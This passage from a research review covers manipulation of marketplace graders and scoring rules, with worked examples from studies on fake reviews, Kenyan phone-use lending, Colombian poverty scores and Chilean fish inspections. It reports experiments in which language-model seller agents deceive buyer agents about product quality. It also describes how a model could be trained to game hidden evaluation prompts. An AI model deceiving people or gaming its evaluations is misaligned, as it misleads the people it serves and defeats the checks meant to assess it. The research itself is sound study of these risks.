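Consumers did better when only the sellers manipulated their descriptions, because the platform still ranked products by quality. Affonso argues that sellers of better products earn more per sale and can afford to spend more on descriptions, but the model's profit formula includes no cost for manipulation. A simpler explanation is that, under the model's rules, manipulation works best near the top of the list, where ranking by quality has already put the best products.

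The harm came from combining paid positions with a buyer that overvalued them. The sellers' manipulation was very harmful when the platform ranked purely by bids, but still helped consumers when bids made up two-thirds of the ranking. When Affonso removed the agent's biases, the extra harm from the platform and sellers adapting together almost disappeared. The simulation therefore identifies a way that harm could arise, but the 37.1% figure is not a forecast for a real marketplace.

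In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. Sellers could make a high- or low-quality product and advertise it as either. With prices fixed, a seller earned $4 on a high-quality product advertised honestly, $1 on a low-quality product advertised honestly, and $6 on a low-quality product advertised as high-quality. Buyers learned the true quality after each purchase and left ratings.

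In one version of the market, only ratings discouraged lying. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. The deposit for a high-quality claim was $8, so a seller caught lying lost $2 overall. If buyers successfully challenge a share *p* of false claims, a lie earns $6 − $8*p* on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale once *p* exceeds 25%.

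Warrants reduced the average number of deceptive sales from 45.8 to 14.0 per run and benefited both buyers and honest trade. But there were only five runs of each version, and the number of deceptive sales varied widely between them. In separate tests, where sellers could communicate and were under financial pressure, deceptive sales averaged fewer than ten even without warrants, so details of the set-up may matter as much as the warrant. The design also relies on buyers being able to check quality after a purchase. They can spot a cracked phone but not a convincing fake handbag.

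In *Agent Bazaar*'s used-car market, the deceptive operator had to lie, so the market tested how well buyers protected themselves. There were twelve buyers and twelve sellers, and the operator controlled up to nine of the sellers. When one of these sellers got a poor reputation, the operator replaced it with a new identity whose reputation started at 0.8 out of 1.

The buyers resisted fraud fairly well. It brought in less than 5% of revenue with three deceptive sellers and 10% to 17% with nine. Buyers running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 accepted more fraudulent offers than those running Gemini 3 Flash. Buyers also became more cautious, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. The deceptive sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, while honest sellers kept nearly perfect ones. Ordinary buyer agents didn't use this difference consistently. With six deceptive sellers, instructing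 buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30%.

These results come from three runs per setting, and every seller used Gemini 3 Flash. Buyers learned a car's true quality immediately after buying it, which gave them much better feedback than most real buyers get.

### Listings that the platform writes

*JD Oxygen AI Item Center (Oxygen AIIC) V1* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese marketplace JD.com uses AI to produce much of the product information on its site. A merchant uploads a main picture or a title, and the system identifies the category and brand and fills in details such as material or sleeve length. The system completes more than 80% of the core details automatically.

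JD also rewrites sales copy and improves product pictures. It trains its models on pictures that have led to many purchases, and tests new versions against old ones. Merchants can hand this work over entirely. JD reports that optimizing listings this way raised the click-through rate by about 9%. Clicks measure how attractive a listing is, so this figure doesn't show whether buyers got more suitable products.

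The same product database supplies JD's AI shopping assistants, which answer questions and compare products, so JD both helps write the listings and runs the agents that read them. This can make comparisons fairer, because a merchant no longer loses to a competitor for forgetting to mention a lamp's material. It also gives the platform more influence over which merchants win sales. Allouah and colleagues suggest that as agents give less weight to sponsored listings, improving sellers' titles and images could become a more powerful way for platforms to increase sales.

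Automatically generated product details can be wrong. JD reports that 94.2% of the details its system produces are correct. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the system might infer from "Nordic-style desk lamp" that the shade is made of wood. To reduce such errors, JD checks whether each detail follows from the information supplied and trains the model to answer "not mentioned" when it doesn't.

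That check can catch claims the model made up, but not false claims in the merchant's own text. If a merchant's title falsely calls a jacket waterproof, "waterproof" follows from the information supplied, so it passes the check. The system could then copy the claim into a structured field, which a shopping agent may use more easily than the original title.

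## Scoring rules that allow for manipulation

Sellers can alter most of what a grader reads, including photographs, descriptions and reviews. Ignoring all these features would discard a lot of useful information, so an operator could instead give them less weight than past data would justify. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) shows when this makes the grader's estimates more accurate.

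One of their examples is a sales platform where some sellers pay for fake reviews. Suppose the platform gives each seller a review score, which rises with every good review, and uses it to estimate the seller's quality. The score it observes is

*x* = *q* + *mwg*.

Here *q* is the score the seller would get from genuine buyers alone, which is what the platform wants to know. The rest is distortion, which grows with the weight *w* the platform puts on the score, the seller's gaming ability *g*, and the ease *m* with which sellers in general can alter the score.

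This formula follows if adding *b* points costs a seller *b*²/(2*mg*), so that each extra point costs more than the one before. The next point costs *b*/(*mg*) and brings in *w*, so the seller stops when the two are equal, at *b* = *mwg*.

### Why a lower weight helps

Suppose half of all sellers have a genuine score of 60 and the other half 40. The platform starts from the average quality of 50 and raises or lowers its estimate by a weight *w* for each point a seller's score is above or below the market average. In each group, half the sellers never buy reviews, and the other half buy enough to add 20*w* points to their scores.

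Before anyone buys reviews, the score equals the seller's quality, so a platform fitting past data would give the score a weight of 1. Once it does, good and bad honest sellers still score 60 and 40, but good and bad sellers who buy reviews score 80 and 60. A good honest seller now gets the same score as a bad seller with fake reviews. The average score is 60 but the average quality is 50, so the platform subtracts 10 from each score and estimates the four kinds of seller at 50, 30, 70 and 50. Each estimate is wrong by 10 points, for a mean squared error of 100. The platform would do equally well if it ignored reviews and estimated everyone at 50.

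For any weight, the mean squared error in this example is

100(1 − *w*)² + 100*w*⁴.

The first term is large when the weight is too low, because the platform then understates real differences between sellers. The second term comes from fake reviews. It grows very quickly as the weight rises, because sellers buy more fake reviews and each one counts for more.

| Weight | Points added by sellers who buy reviews | Mean squared error |
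|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.59 | 11.8 | 29 |
| 0.68 | 13.6 | 32 |
| 0.74 | 14.8 | 37 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 |

The best weight is 0.59. It makes the estimates for honest good sellers too low, but it discourages enough fake reviews to more than make up for that.

### The temptation to raise the weight again

Suppose the platform adopts a weight of 0.59 and later checks it against new data. The weight that best fits those data is the covariance of score and quality divided by the variance of the score, or 100/(100 + 100*w*²), which is 0.74 when *w* = 0.59. The platform's analysts would conclude that it was giving reviews too little weight, and they would be right for those data. If the platform switched to 0.74 and sellers didn't react, the error would fall from 29 to 26.

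But sellers do react by buying more reviews, since each one now counts for more, and the error rises to 37. If the platform keeps refitting, its weight goes from 0.74 to 0.64, 0.71 and 0.67, and eventually settles at 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it. The error is then 32, which is still higher than it was at a weight of 0.59.

Refitting settles where *w* + *w*³ = 1, while the best weight satisfies *w* + 2*w*³ = 1. The extra *w*³ accounts for the additional fake reviews that a higher weight would bring, whereas refitting takes the existing ones as given. A weight of 0.68 already fits the data as well as possible, so a small cut barely worsens the fit but immediately reduces the number of fake reviews. Frankel and Kartik proved that in their linear model the best weight is always below any positive weight at which refitting settles.

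To keep its weight at 0.59, the platform must be able to commit to a rule that its own data seem to contradict, and it must be large enough for sellers to notice. If many shopping agents read the same public review score, one agent that gives the score less weight hardly changes how many fake reviews sellers buy, and it gives up information that its competitors use. Frankel and Kartik make this argument about banks and credit scores, and conclude that competition pushes everyone towards the refitted weight.

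The size of the benefit depends on how sellers differ. If they all added the same number of points, the platform could subtract that number and rank them perfectly, much as it could raise the threshold for polished phones when every seller paid the same price per point. Sellers who are better at gaming the score may also have worse products, since those who buy reviews may be the ones who cut corners. When this link is strong, the refitted rule is almost useless and the committed rule almost perfect for some values in the model.

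The advice can also reverse if the platform wants to estimate gaming ability as well as quality. A platform that earns commission may want this because it may value sellers who are good at promoting themselves. If gaming ability and quality are unrelated and *m* is 1, the best weight is higher than the refitted one once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the platform wants to estimate.

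### Measuring the cost of manipulation in Kenya

A real grader uses many features, and its operator needs to know how easily people can change each one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in a field experiment, used the measurements to build a scoring rule, and tested the rule on people who could earn money by gaming it. They know of no earlier work that did all of this under real manipulation.

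The participants were 1,557 smartphone owners who could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. They installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including the number of calls and texts. The app imitated lending apps popular in Kenya that base loan sizes on phone use. People have an incentive to game such apps. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

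In some weeks, participants received a flat payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their normal behaviour. In others, the app offered them money to change one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The size of the reward was also random, and it was sometimes a deduction. Because the rewards were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to them.

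The model assumes that changing a behaviour by *b* units costs *cb*²/2, so someone who earns *p* cents per unit changes it by *p*/*c*. The estimated *c* for sending texts was 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more a week. For making calls, *c* was 0.48, so the same reward would produce only about two more calls. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

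These estimates are rough. Rewarding one behaviour sometimes changed another, for example when people texted friends to ask for a call. The researchers could not measure most of these side effects precisely, so they left them out of their final model.

#### Building the rule

The standard rule used LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, to find the weights that best predicted a characteristic such as income from people's behaviour in weeks without rewards.

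To build the manipulation-robust rule, the researchers used the estimated costs to predict how people would change their behaviour under each possible set of weights. They then chose the weights with the smallest error on the changed behaviour. They couldn't observe each new person's gaming ability, so they averaged over its estimated distribution. Both rules used at most three behaviours so that participants could understand them.

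The table shows the two rules for income. The weights are in US cents per call or text.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost (*c*) | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule put 73% less weight on texts sent, but only 13% less on calls, which are harder to change. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate. Removing every easily changed behaviour would have been cruder, and it sometimes made predictions worse in the researchers' simulations.

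#### Testing the rule

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as high income. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn by making more calls or sending fewer texts. The researchers assigned the rules and the level of disclosure at random, and repeated the test with seven other characteristics, including intelligence and marital status.

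The next table combines all eight. The error is the root mean squared difference between the payments people received under the rule and the payments they would have received if the rule had used their true characteristics.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

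When participants knew the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's (*p* = 0.021), based on 1,298 weekly observations for the robust rule and 1,246 for the standard one. For income alone, the robust rule's error was $3.48 and the standard rule's was $3.68, but with only 74 and 90 observations the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.495).

Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. Disclosing a robust rule instead gave an error only 9% higher than that of the hidden standard rule. An operator that has to explain its decisions, or expects sellers to work them out anyway, therefore has a good reason to use a robust rule.

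The experiment is better evidence about limiting damage from manipulation than about making accurate predictions. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and in intelligence, so for those two characteristics, even a rule that nobody gamed was barely better than paying everyone the same amount. The model also overestimated the standard rule's error after disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule, $4.02, was close to the actual $4.13.

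#### Estimating costs in a marketplace

A marketplace could run a similar experiment on delivery times by offering random groups of sellers different bonuses for faster dispatch. It could hardly do the same with review scores, because the bonuses would reward some sellers for buying fake reviews. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that market prices can sometimes replace an experiment, and the price of a fake review would be a reasonable starting point.

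Another option is to ask people. The researchers had 171 people, including research staff and online workers, predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. Still, the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) shows that such guesses can be useful. In a simulation where people knew the formula for income, the predicted error was $3.88 for the standard rule, $3.64 for a rule based on the guesses, and $3.59 for one based on measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses didn't help. A platform with only rough cost estimates might therefore get much of the benefit for some features and none for others.

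### When retraining settles and when it cycles

Many operators wait for sellers to adapt and then retrain, rather than estimating costs. This is a repeated game in which each side responds to the other's last move. In the review example, the process settled at a weight of 0.68, but it doesn't settle if sellers respond too strongly.

If buying reviews becomes three times as easy, *m* rises from 1 to 3, and a weight of 1 would lead the sellers who buy reviews to add 60 points instead of 20. Each round of retraining then turns a weight of *w* into 1/(1 + 9*w*²), and the weight ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13.

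When the platform gives reviews a weight of 0.13, they hardly matter, so sellers buy few and the scores look trustworthy. The platform retrains on these clean data and raises the weight to 0.87. Sellers then add 52 points, which makes the scores almost useless, and the next retraining returns the weight to 0.13. Even if the platform always corrects for the average number of added points, its mean squared error alternates between 524 and 76. The error would be 100 if the platform ignored reviews and 56 if it committed to a weight of one-third.

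In this example, retraining settles if *m* is at most 2. Above that, it generally ends up alternating between two weights that sum to 1 and multiply to 1/*m*². This fits the theory of performative prediction, whose guarantee that retraining settles holds only if sellers' responses are weak enough. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that if any one of the theory's conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

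The Kenya researchers found a similar cycle in a simulation with three behaviours. The original rule had a squared error of 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced this to 1,491, but the next round raised it to 4,215. After a thousand rounds, the rules were still alternating between very large and somewhat smaller errors. Yet each rule had an error below 2 on its training data, so an operator who looked only at those data would have thought every new rule was excellent. The robust rule had an error of 7.27 on its training data and 6.86 in use.

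Retraining on data from every past round, instead of only the latest, can dampen the swings. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports a different simulation in which this approach came within 10% of the robust rule's error after about a hundred rounds. But the first two rules had errors of 3,961 and 626, compared with 1.9 for the robust rule. A marketplace might lose many of its buyers before the process settled.

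#### Why a stable model may not be a good one

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use leaves it unchanged. They call it optimal if it has the lowest error of any model when each is measured on the data that results from its own use. The review weights of 0.68 and 0.59 illustrate the difference.

A model can also affect the outcome directly, without any seller adapting. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same arithmetic applies to a marketplace that predicts which listings will sell within a week and promotes those with the best chances. Suppose that if predictions had no effect, listings with studio photographs would sell 60% of the time and other listings 40%. Suppose also that for every 10 percentage points the prediction is above or below 50%, promotion moves the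 actual chance 2 points in the same direction.

If the platform first predicts a 60% chance of sale for a listing with a studio photograph, the actual chance becomes 62%. Retraining raises the prediction to 62%, then 62.4%, and it settles at 62.5%, where it matches the actual chance. But the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is 66.7%, even though only 63.3% of those listings then sell. Overstating the chance makes sales slightly more predictable, which reduces the error from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

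In this case the optimal model puts more weight on the photograph than the stable model does, whereas the optimal weight on reviews was lower than the stable one. So reducing a stable model's weights won't always correct it. The platform also needs to consider whether minimizing prediction error is the right goal, because here it becomes more accurate by steering buyers towards listings with studio photographs, whether or not those products suit them better.

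Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together if the training loss is strongly curved and neither the loss nor the data change too sharply. This should somewhat reassure an operator whose model has stabilized under retraining, but only if the operator should be aiming for accuracy.

### Rules that encourage real improvement

Buying a fake review doesn't improve a seller's products, and making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income. But some behaviours do cause the outcome being predicted, such as studying for a test, and Björkegren and colleagues say that their 2020 model leaves these out. For such behaviours, the advice to give less weight to whatever people can easily change may be wrong. A marketplace that wants parcels to arrive intact, for example, should be pleased if sellers can cheaply improve their packing. Frankel and Kartik likewise note that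 a designer who wants more of a behaviour will put more weight on it than accuracy alone would justify.

Kleinberg and Raghavan study which kinds of effort a scoring rule can encourage. In their model, a person divides effort among several activities, each of which raises some of the features the rule measures. The person cares only about how much each activity raises the score for the effort it takes.

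Suppose an hour spent buying fake reviews adds 3 points to a seller's review score. An hour of more careful packing makes buyers happier, which adds 2 points to the review score, and it also adds 2 points to a separate score for undamaged deliveries. If the platform counts only reviews, the seller buys fake ones. If it also counts undamaged deliveries, with a weight of *v* compared with 1 for reviews, an hour of packing earns 2 + 2*v* points, which is more than the 3 points from fake reviews whenever *v* is above one-half.

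Suppose a dishonest service can fake delivery records as well, so an hour of cheating adds 3 points to both scores. No choice of positive weights can make packing the better option, because an hour of cheating raises both scores more than an hour of packing does. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a rule that never penalizes higher feature values can't encourage an activity if less effort spent another way would produce feature values at least as high. They also proved that a linear rule with the right weights is enough when no such alternative exists. In this example, the platform needs a feature that the service can't fake, such as the number of damaged goods that buyers return.

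The platform also has to know which activities improve quality. Miller, Milli and Hardt argue that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. Suppose sellers who post parcels quickly also have more satisfied buyers. Fast posting may please buyers, or well-organized sellers may tend both to post quickly and to describe their goods accurately. Both explanations fit the same past data, so a grader that predicts satisfaction from posting speed would be equally accurate under either.

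If the platform starts to reward fast posting, sellers will speed up. Buyers will become more satisfied if speed causes satisfaction, but otherwise their satisfaction will stay the same and the grader will overrate the sellers. A method that always correctly predicted whether rewarding speed would lead to improvement would therefore also show whether speed causes satisfaction. More data of the same kind can't settle the question, but the platform could run a trial in which it rewards a random group of sellers for speed and measures their buyers' satisfaction.

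### Grading only on causes

If a platform knows which features affect quality, it could ignore all the others. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, examine when this works. They call a feature causal if it directly affects the outcome, and spurious if it predicts the outcome only because some unobserved factor affects both. In their loan example, income may affect whether a borrower repays, while education may predict repayment only because the borrower's social background affects both.

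For a seller of glassware, padding is a causal feature because it protects the glass. A printed box with the shop's logo may be a spurious feature. Careful sellers tend to use such boxes, so the boxes predict fewer breakages, but they don't prevent any. A careless seller can get a better score by buying the boxes if the grader counts them, but has to protect the glass if the grader counts only padding.

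Góis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a grader that uses only causal features can make no mistakes after subjects adapt. Suppose padding has a score, and a parcel needs 40 points to survive a gentle courier and 60 to survive a rough one. The platform doesn't know which courier a seller will get, so it can't predict whether a parcel that scores at least 40 but less than 60 will survive. No threshold can grade these sellers perfectly if they don't adapt.

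If the platform sets the threshold at 60 and every seller can afford to add at least 20 points, those who start between 40 and 60 add enough padding to pass, and their parcels then survive either courier. Sellers who start below 40 either reach 60 and deserve to pass, or stay where they are and deserve to fail. The platform doesn't need to know exactly how many points sellers can afford, as long as it is at least 20. A platform that raises its threshold to offset the polishing of phones does need to know the number, because polishing raises a phone's score without making the phone any better.

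The theorem needs strong assumptions. The unobserved factor can create uncertainty only within a limited range, and every seller in that range must be able to improve enough to leave it. If sellers could add only 10 points, those between 40 and 50 would fail even when a gentle courier would have delivered their parcels intact. The theorem also assumes that padding and the courier together completely determine whether the glass breaks. The theorem can't help with authenticity, because sellers can't improve it.

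When these assumptions fail, a grader that ignores spurious features loses useful information. The printed boxes did help show which sellers were careful, but a grader that uses them risks larger errors once sellers start buying boxes to raise their scores. Góis and colleagues divide the error after adaptation into a part caused by this kind of change and a part caused by leaving features out. Which grader is better depends on which part is larger, so a spurious feature that sellers rarely change may still be worth using.

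Góis and colleagues also argue that sellers themselves may benefit from a stricter grader. Milli and colleagues found that raising the threshold burdens honest people, but in their model the features had no effect on the outcome. Suppose a pass is worth $30 to a glassware seller, and one grader gives it for printed boxes, which cost $5. The seller gains $25 at first but keeps only $5 after paying $20 in refunds for breakages. Another grader gives the pass for proper padding, which costs $15 and prevents the refunds, so the seller keeps $15. A seller who thinks only about the immediate gain prefers the grader that counts boxes, but ends up $10 better off with the one that counts padding. Góis and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data, so they haven't shown how often real subjects would benefit in this way.

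## Secrecy, unpredictable inspection and penalties

A platform that gives less weight to easily faked features can publish its rule and still limit the damage from gaming. Many operators instead keep the rule secret and retrain the grader from time to time, which Björkegren and colleagues call the "industry approach". This approach works only while sellers can't find out what the grader rewards.

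### How sellers learn a secret rule

Every verdict reveals something about the rule, so a seller can find a threshold by resubmitting, as with the treated trading cards. Sellers can also pool their results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* describes a German campaign, OpenSCHUFA, that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the country's secret credit score.

Other people sell or give away advice. Businesses spend many millions of dollars a year on search-engine optimization, changing their websites to rank higher. In 2020, Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". Some of this advice is surely wrong, but anyone who submits often can test it.

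Each verdict gives a seller some information about how the grader works, so frequent sellers learn fastest. A counterfeiter with 200 listings a month gets 200 verdicts, compared with one for someone selling a single handbag. Secrecy lasts longest against occasional sellers, most of whom are probably honest.

### What disclosure offers and what it costs

A seller who knows the rule can see what to improve and can challenge a mistaken verdict. Disclosure also gives people without well-informed friends the same information as everyone else. The European Union's data-protection law requires operators to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

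The argument for secrecy is that it makes gaming harder, and in the Kenyan phone experiment the ordinary rule did work better while it was hidden. But an operator that relies on secrecy is very vulnerable if the rule leaks, especially if the operator needs months to learn which verdicts were wrong.

Secrecy can also make a grader less accurate, because honest sellers have to guess what it requires. In the earlier phone example, a threshold of 80 was perfectly accurate because owners of good phones, whose scores started at 60 or above, paid for up to 20 extra points to reach it.

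Suppose the platform hides its threshold of 80 and sellers guess 78. Owners of good phones between 60 and 78 pay to reach 78 and fail. Those between 78 and 80 think they already pass, so they do nothing and also fail. The platform refuses 20 good phones because sellers guessed two points too low. If sellers guess 82 instead, most of them overspend but pass. Only the two good phones between 60 and 62 fail, because their owners think the label is out of reach.

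In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in error the price of opacity. It is the error when subjects respond to their estimate of the rule, minus the error when they respond to the real rule. In the phone example, it is 20 percentage points for a guess of 78 and 2 for a guess of 82.

They proved that secrecy changes verdicts only from pass to fail. Some of these changes correct mistakes, but there can't be more corrections than mistakes the published rule would have made. Secrecy therefore reduces accuracy whenever the share of people who lose a pass is more than twice the published rule's error rate. If 20% lose a pass and the published rule is wrong 5% of the time, at most 5 percentage points are corrections and at least 15 are new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 10 points.

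Secrecy can also be a net benefit. If the platform had left its threshold at 60 and sellers guessed 58, the 20 bad phones between 40 and 60 would all fail. Secrecy helps in this case because the sellers just below the threshold are dishonest, but once a platform has raised its threshold to allow for gaming, many of the sellers just below it are honest.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of secrecy on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Each simulated borrower estimated the approval rule from a sample of other people's results. Keeping the rule secret raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and by about 4 points even when each borrower saw 4,096 results. With the smallest samples, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the deserving borrowers it would have approved if published.

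The researchers also let borrowers learn from their contacts in Prosper's real social network. One borrower's original application would have got her a loan, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule and changed her application to one that failed. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which groups see different examples of a secret rule's decisions and end up with unequal outcomes. No real borrower changed an application in the Prosper test, so the test can't show how large the effect would be in a marketplace.

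### A published formula in Colombia

Disclosure clearly did harm in Colombia. Between 1994 and 2003, municipalities interviewed households in poorer neighbourhoods and gave each family a poverty score from 0 to 100. Urban families that scored 47 or less qualified for subsidized health insurance, and later for other benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people.

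Some time after July 1997, the central government gave local officials the exact formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people dropped abruptly just above a score of 47, and the drop grew over the following years. Separate household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no such drop.

Camacho and Conover also found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of people in a national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, and all scored 31.

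Most of the recorded scores followed correctly from the recorded answers, so the cheating mainly involved changing answers. The 45,000 people lived in different neighbourhoods but shared a supervisor and a data-entry clerk, which points to central manipulation. Camacho and Conover focus on officials looking for votes, and the jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. Björkegren and colleagues, citing the later published version of the study, put the manipulation at 7% of the national health and social security budget.

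Secrecy hadn't kept politics out of the system either. Before officials had the formula, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose around elections. The formula gave officials a more precise way to use the system politically.

The government gave the formula to the people who recorded the data. An applicant who knew the formula would still have had to mislead an interviewer in the house, whereas a clerk only had to type a different answer. A marketplace faces a comparable risk when a shop knows the rule and also takes the photographs. A platform that publishes its rule therefore has more reason to control how it collects the evidence.

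### Unpredictable inspections of fish stalls in Chile

A platform can publish its standard but keep secret when and how closely it will check. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, tested this with the Chilean fisheries agency. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake each September, when the fish reproduce. In 2015, a vendor caught selling hake during the ban faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings, and lost the fish.

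The researchers worked with 106 groups of vendors that each rotated between several street markets. They randomly assigned 83 of the groups to be inspected once or twice a week, on a fixed or irregular schedule. Some areas also received an information campaign asking shoppers not to buy hake. Mystery shoppers made about 900 visits to find out which vendors were still selling it.

The table compares each approach with markets that had neither inspections nor a campaign. The changes cover hake in any form, including hidden fish.

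| Approach | Change in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | −6.0 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | −19.2 | $4.51 |
| Inspections twice a week | −7.0 | $17.79 |
| Inspections once a week | −16.2 | $4.13 |
| Information campaign only | −13.1 | $4.98 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between predictable and unpredictable inspections (*p* = 0.036), but it could easily explain the difference between one and two visits a week (*p* = 0.28).

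Vendors adapted in two main ways. Some hid the hake in a cooler and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and told inspectors it was legal fish caught in August. The rules banned frozen hake too, but inspectors were lenient about it, and many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the inspected stalls that still sold hake were using one of these tricks. Inspections reduced openly displayed hake by 17.8 points but hake in any form by only 13.0, and the smaller reduction was not statistically significant.

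Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the disappointing results of frequent visits with a model in which vendors learn from each visit. They learn that inspections are common, which discourages selling, but also what inspectors overlook. For example, if the daily chance of a visit rises from 30% to 50%, but experience cuts a vendor's chance of a fine during a visit from 100% to 50%, the daily risk of a fine falls from 30% to 25%.

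Vendors also seemed to move their sales to markets that inspectors didn't visit. The agency chose which market in each group to inspect, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison. The government has since expanded the information campaign and made its inspections less predictable, according to *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

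If a marketplace closely examines only expensive goods, or only models with a history of fakes, sellers can predict its checks as easily as those of an inspector who always visits the same market. It could add random close inspections of everything else. It should also look for loopholes like the frozen-fish excuse, because extra checks achieve little while sellers have an easy way around them.

### Hidden test items

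A grader can publish what it tests but keep the questions secret, as schools do with a syllabus and an exam. *LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a proposed marketplace for language models that people have trained further to write in a particular style. A buyer who starts from a model close to the style they want needs less training to reach it. Sellers describe their model's style as a list of numbers and may be tempted to claim a more popular style than the model has.

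The platform checks the claim by giving the model a hidden set of prompts and measuring the style of its answers. If *r* is the claimed style, *y* the measured style and *p* the price, the seller receives for each sale

*p* + λ*p* · max(2⟨*r*, *y*⟩ − ‖*r*‖², −δ).

The product ⟨*r*, *y*⟩ is large when the claim *r* and the measurement *y* agree, and subtracting ‖*r*‖² stops sellers from gaining by exaggerating every number. The setting λ controls how much the check affects payment, and δ limits the deduction.

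In the paper's simulations, λ is 0.6 and δ is 0.2. If the measurement is right on average and the floor doesn't apply, an honest seller of a $100 model receives $160 on average, while a seller whose claim is a squared distance of 0.5 from the truth averages $130. The floor guarantees either seller at least $88, so one unlucky measurement can't ruin an honest seller.

Lying can still be profitable if it attracts enough buyers. If extra copies cost nothing to supply, a seller earns more from 13 sales under the false claim ($1,690) than from ten honest sales ($1,600). Shen and colleagues proved that honesty is the best response only if the profit from extra sales never exceeds the payments lost through the check.

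In a simulated market where 40% of sellers were inclined to misreport, the average error in sellers' claims was 0.424 without a check, 0.147 when the platform checked claims but paid everyone the same, and 0.015 when payment depended on the check. In a test with real models, buyers needed 8.5% fewer training steps than when they relied on sellers' claims alone (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 15.9%).

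The guarantee assumes that sellers don't target the check. A seller who discovered the prompts could train a model to answer those in the popular style and all others in its own style. Drawing fresh prompts for each check would make this harder. There are fewer places to inspect on a handbag, but a platform could still choose at random which seams and fittings the seller must photograph.

### Deliberate randomness in the verdict

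The verdict itself can also be partly random. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example, restated here with phones. Half the phones are good and half are bad, a label is worth $30 to the seller, and making a bad phone look exactly like a good one costs $15. If the platform labels every phone that looks good, sellers disguise all the bad ones and the platform is right only 50% of the time, the same as if it refused every phone.

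Now suppose the platform labels every phone that looks good and half of those that look bad, chosen at random. The owner of a bad phone can expect $15 from the random labeling without a disguise. A disguise would raise this to $30 but costs $15, so the owner gains nothing by using one. Bad phones keep looking bad, so the platform labels only half of them, and its accuracy rises to 75%.

Braverman and Garg also consider efficiency, which they define as accuracy minus what deserving subjects spend on adapting. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a rule that gives nobody a reason to adapt can always achieve the highest possible efficiency. In the example with 100 phones, the chance of a label could rise steadily from zero at a score of 50 to 100% at 70. Each point would add $1.50 of expected value, exactly what a point costs to gain. The platform would make five mistakes on average.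 A fixed threshold of 80 makes none, but honest sellers spend $300 to reach it. If each mistake does $30 of harm, the gradual rule's five mistakes cost $150.

A promise to use a random rule is hard for the platform to keep. When nobody disguises a phone, the platform can see which ones are bad and would be more accurate if it refused them all. Sellers who expect it to do so will go back to disguising them. Braverman and Garg proved that every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule has this problem. The law may also require identical applicants to get identical results. And a seller who can relist a phone after losing has a seven in eight chance of winning at least one of three draws, so the platform would have to keep a record of each phone's result.

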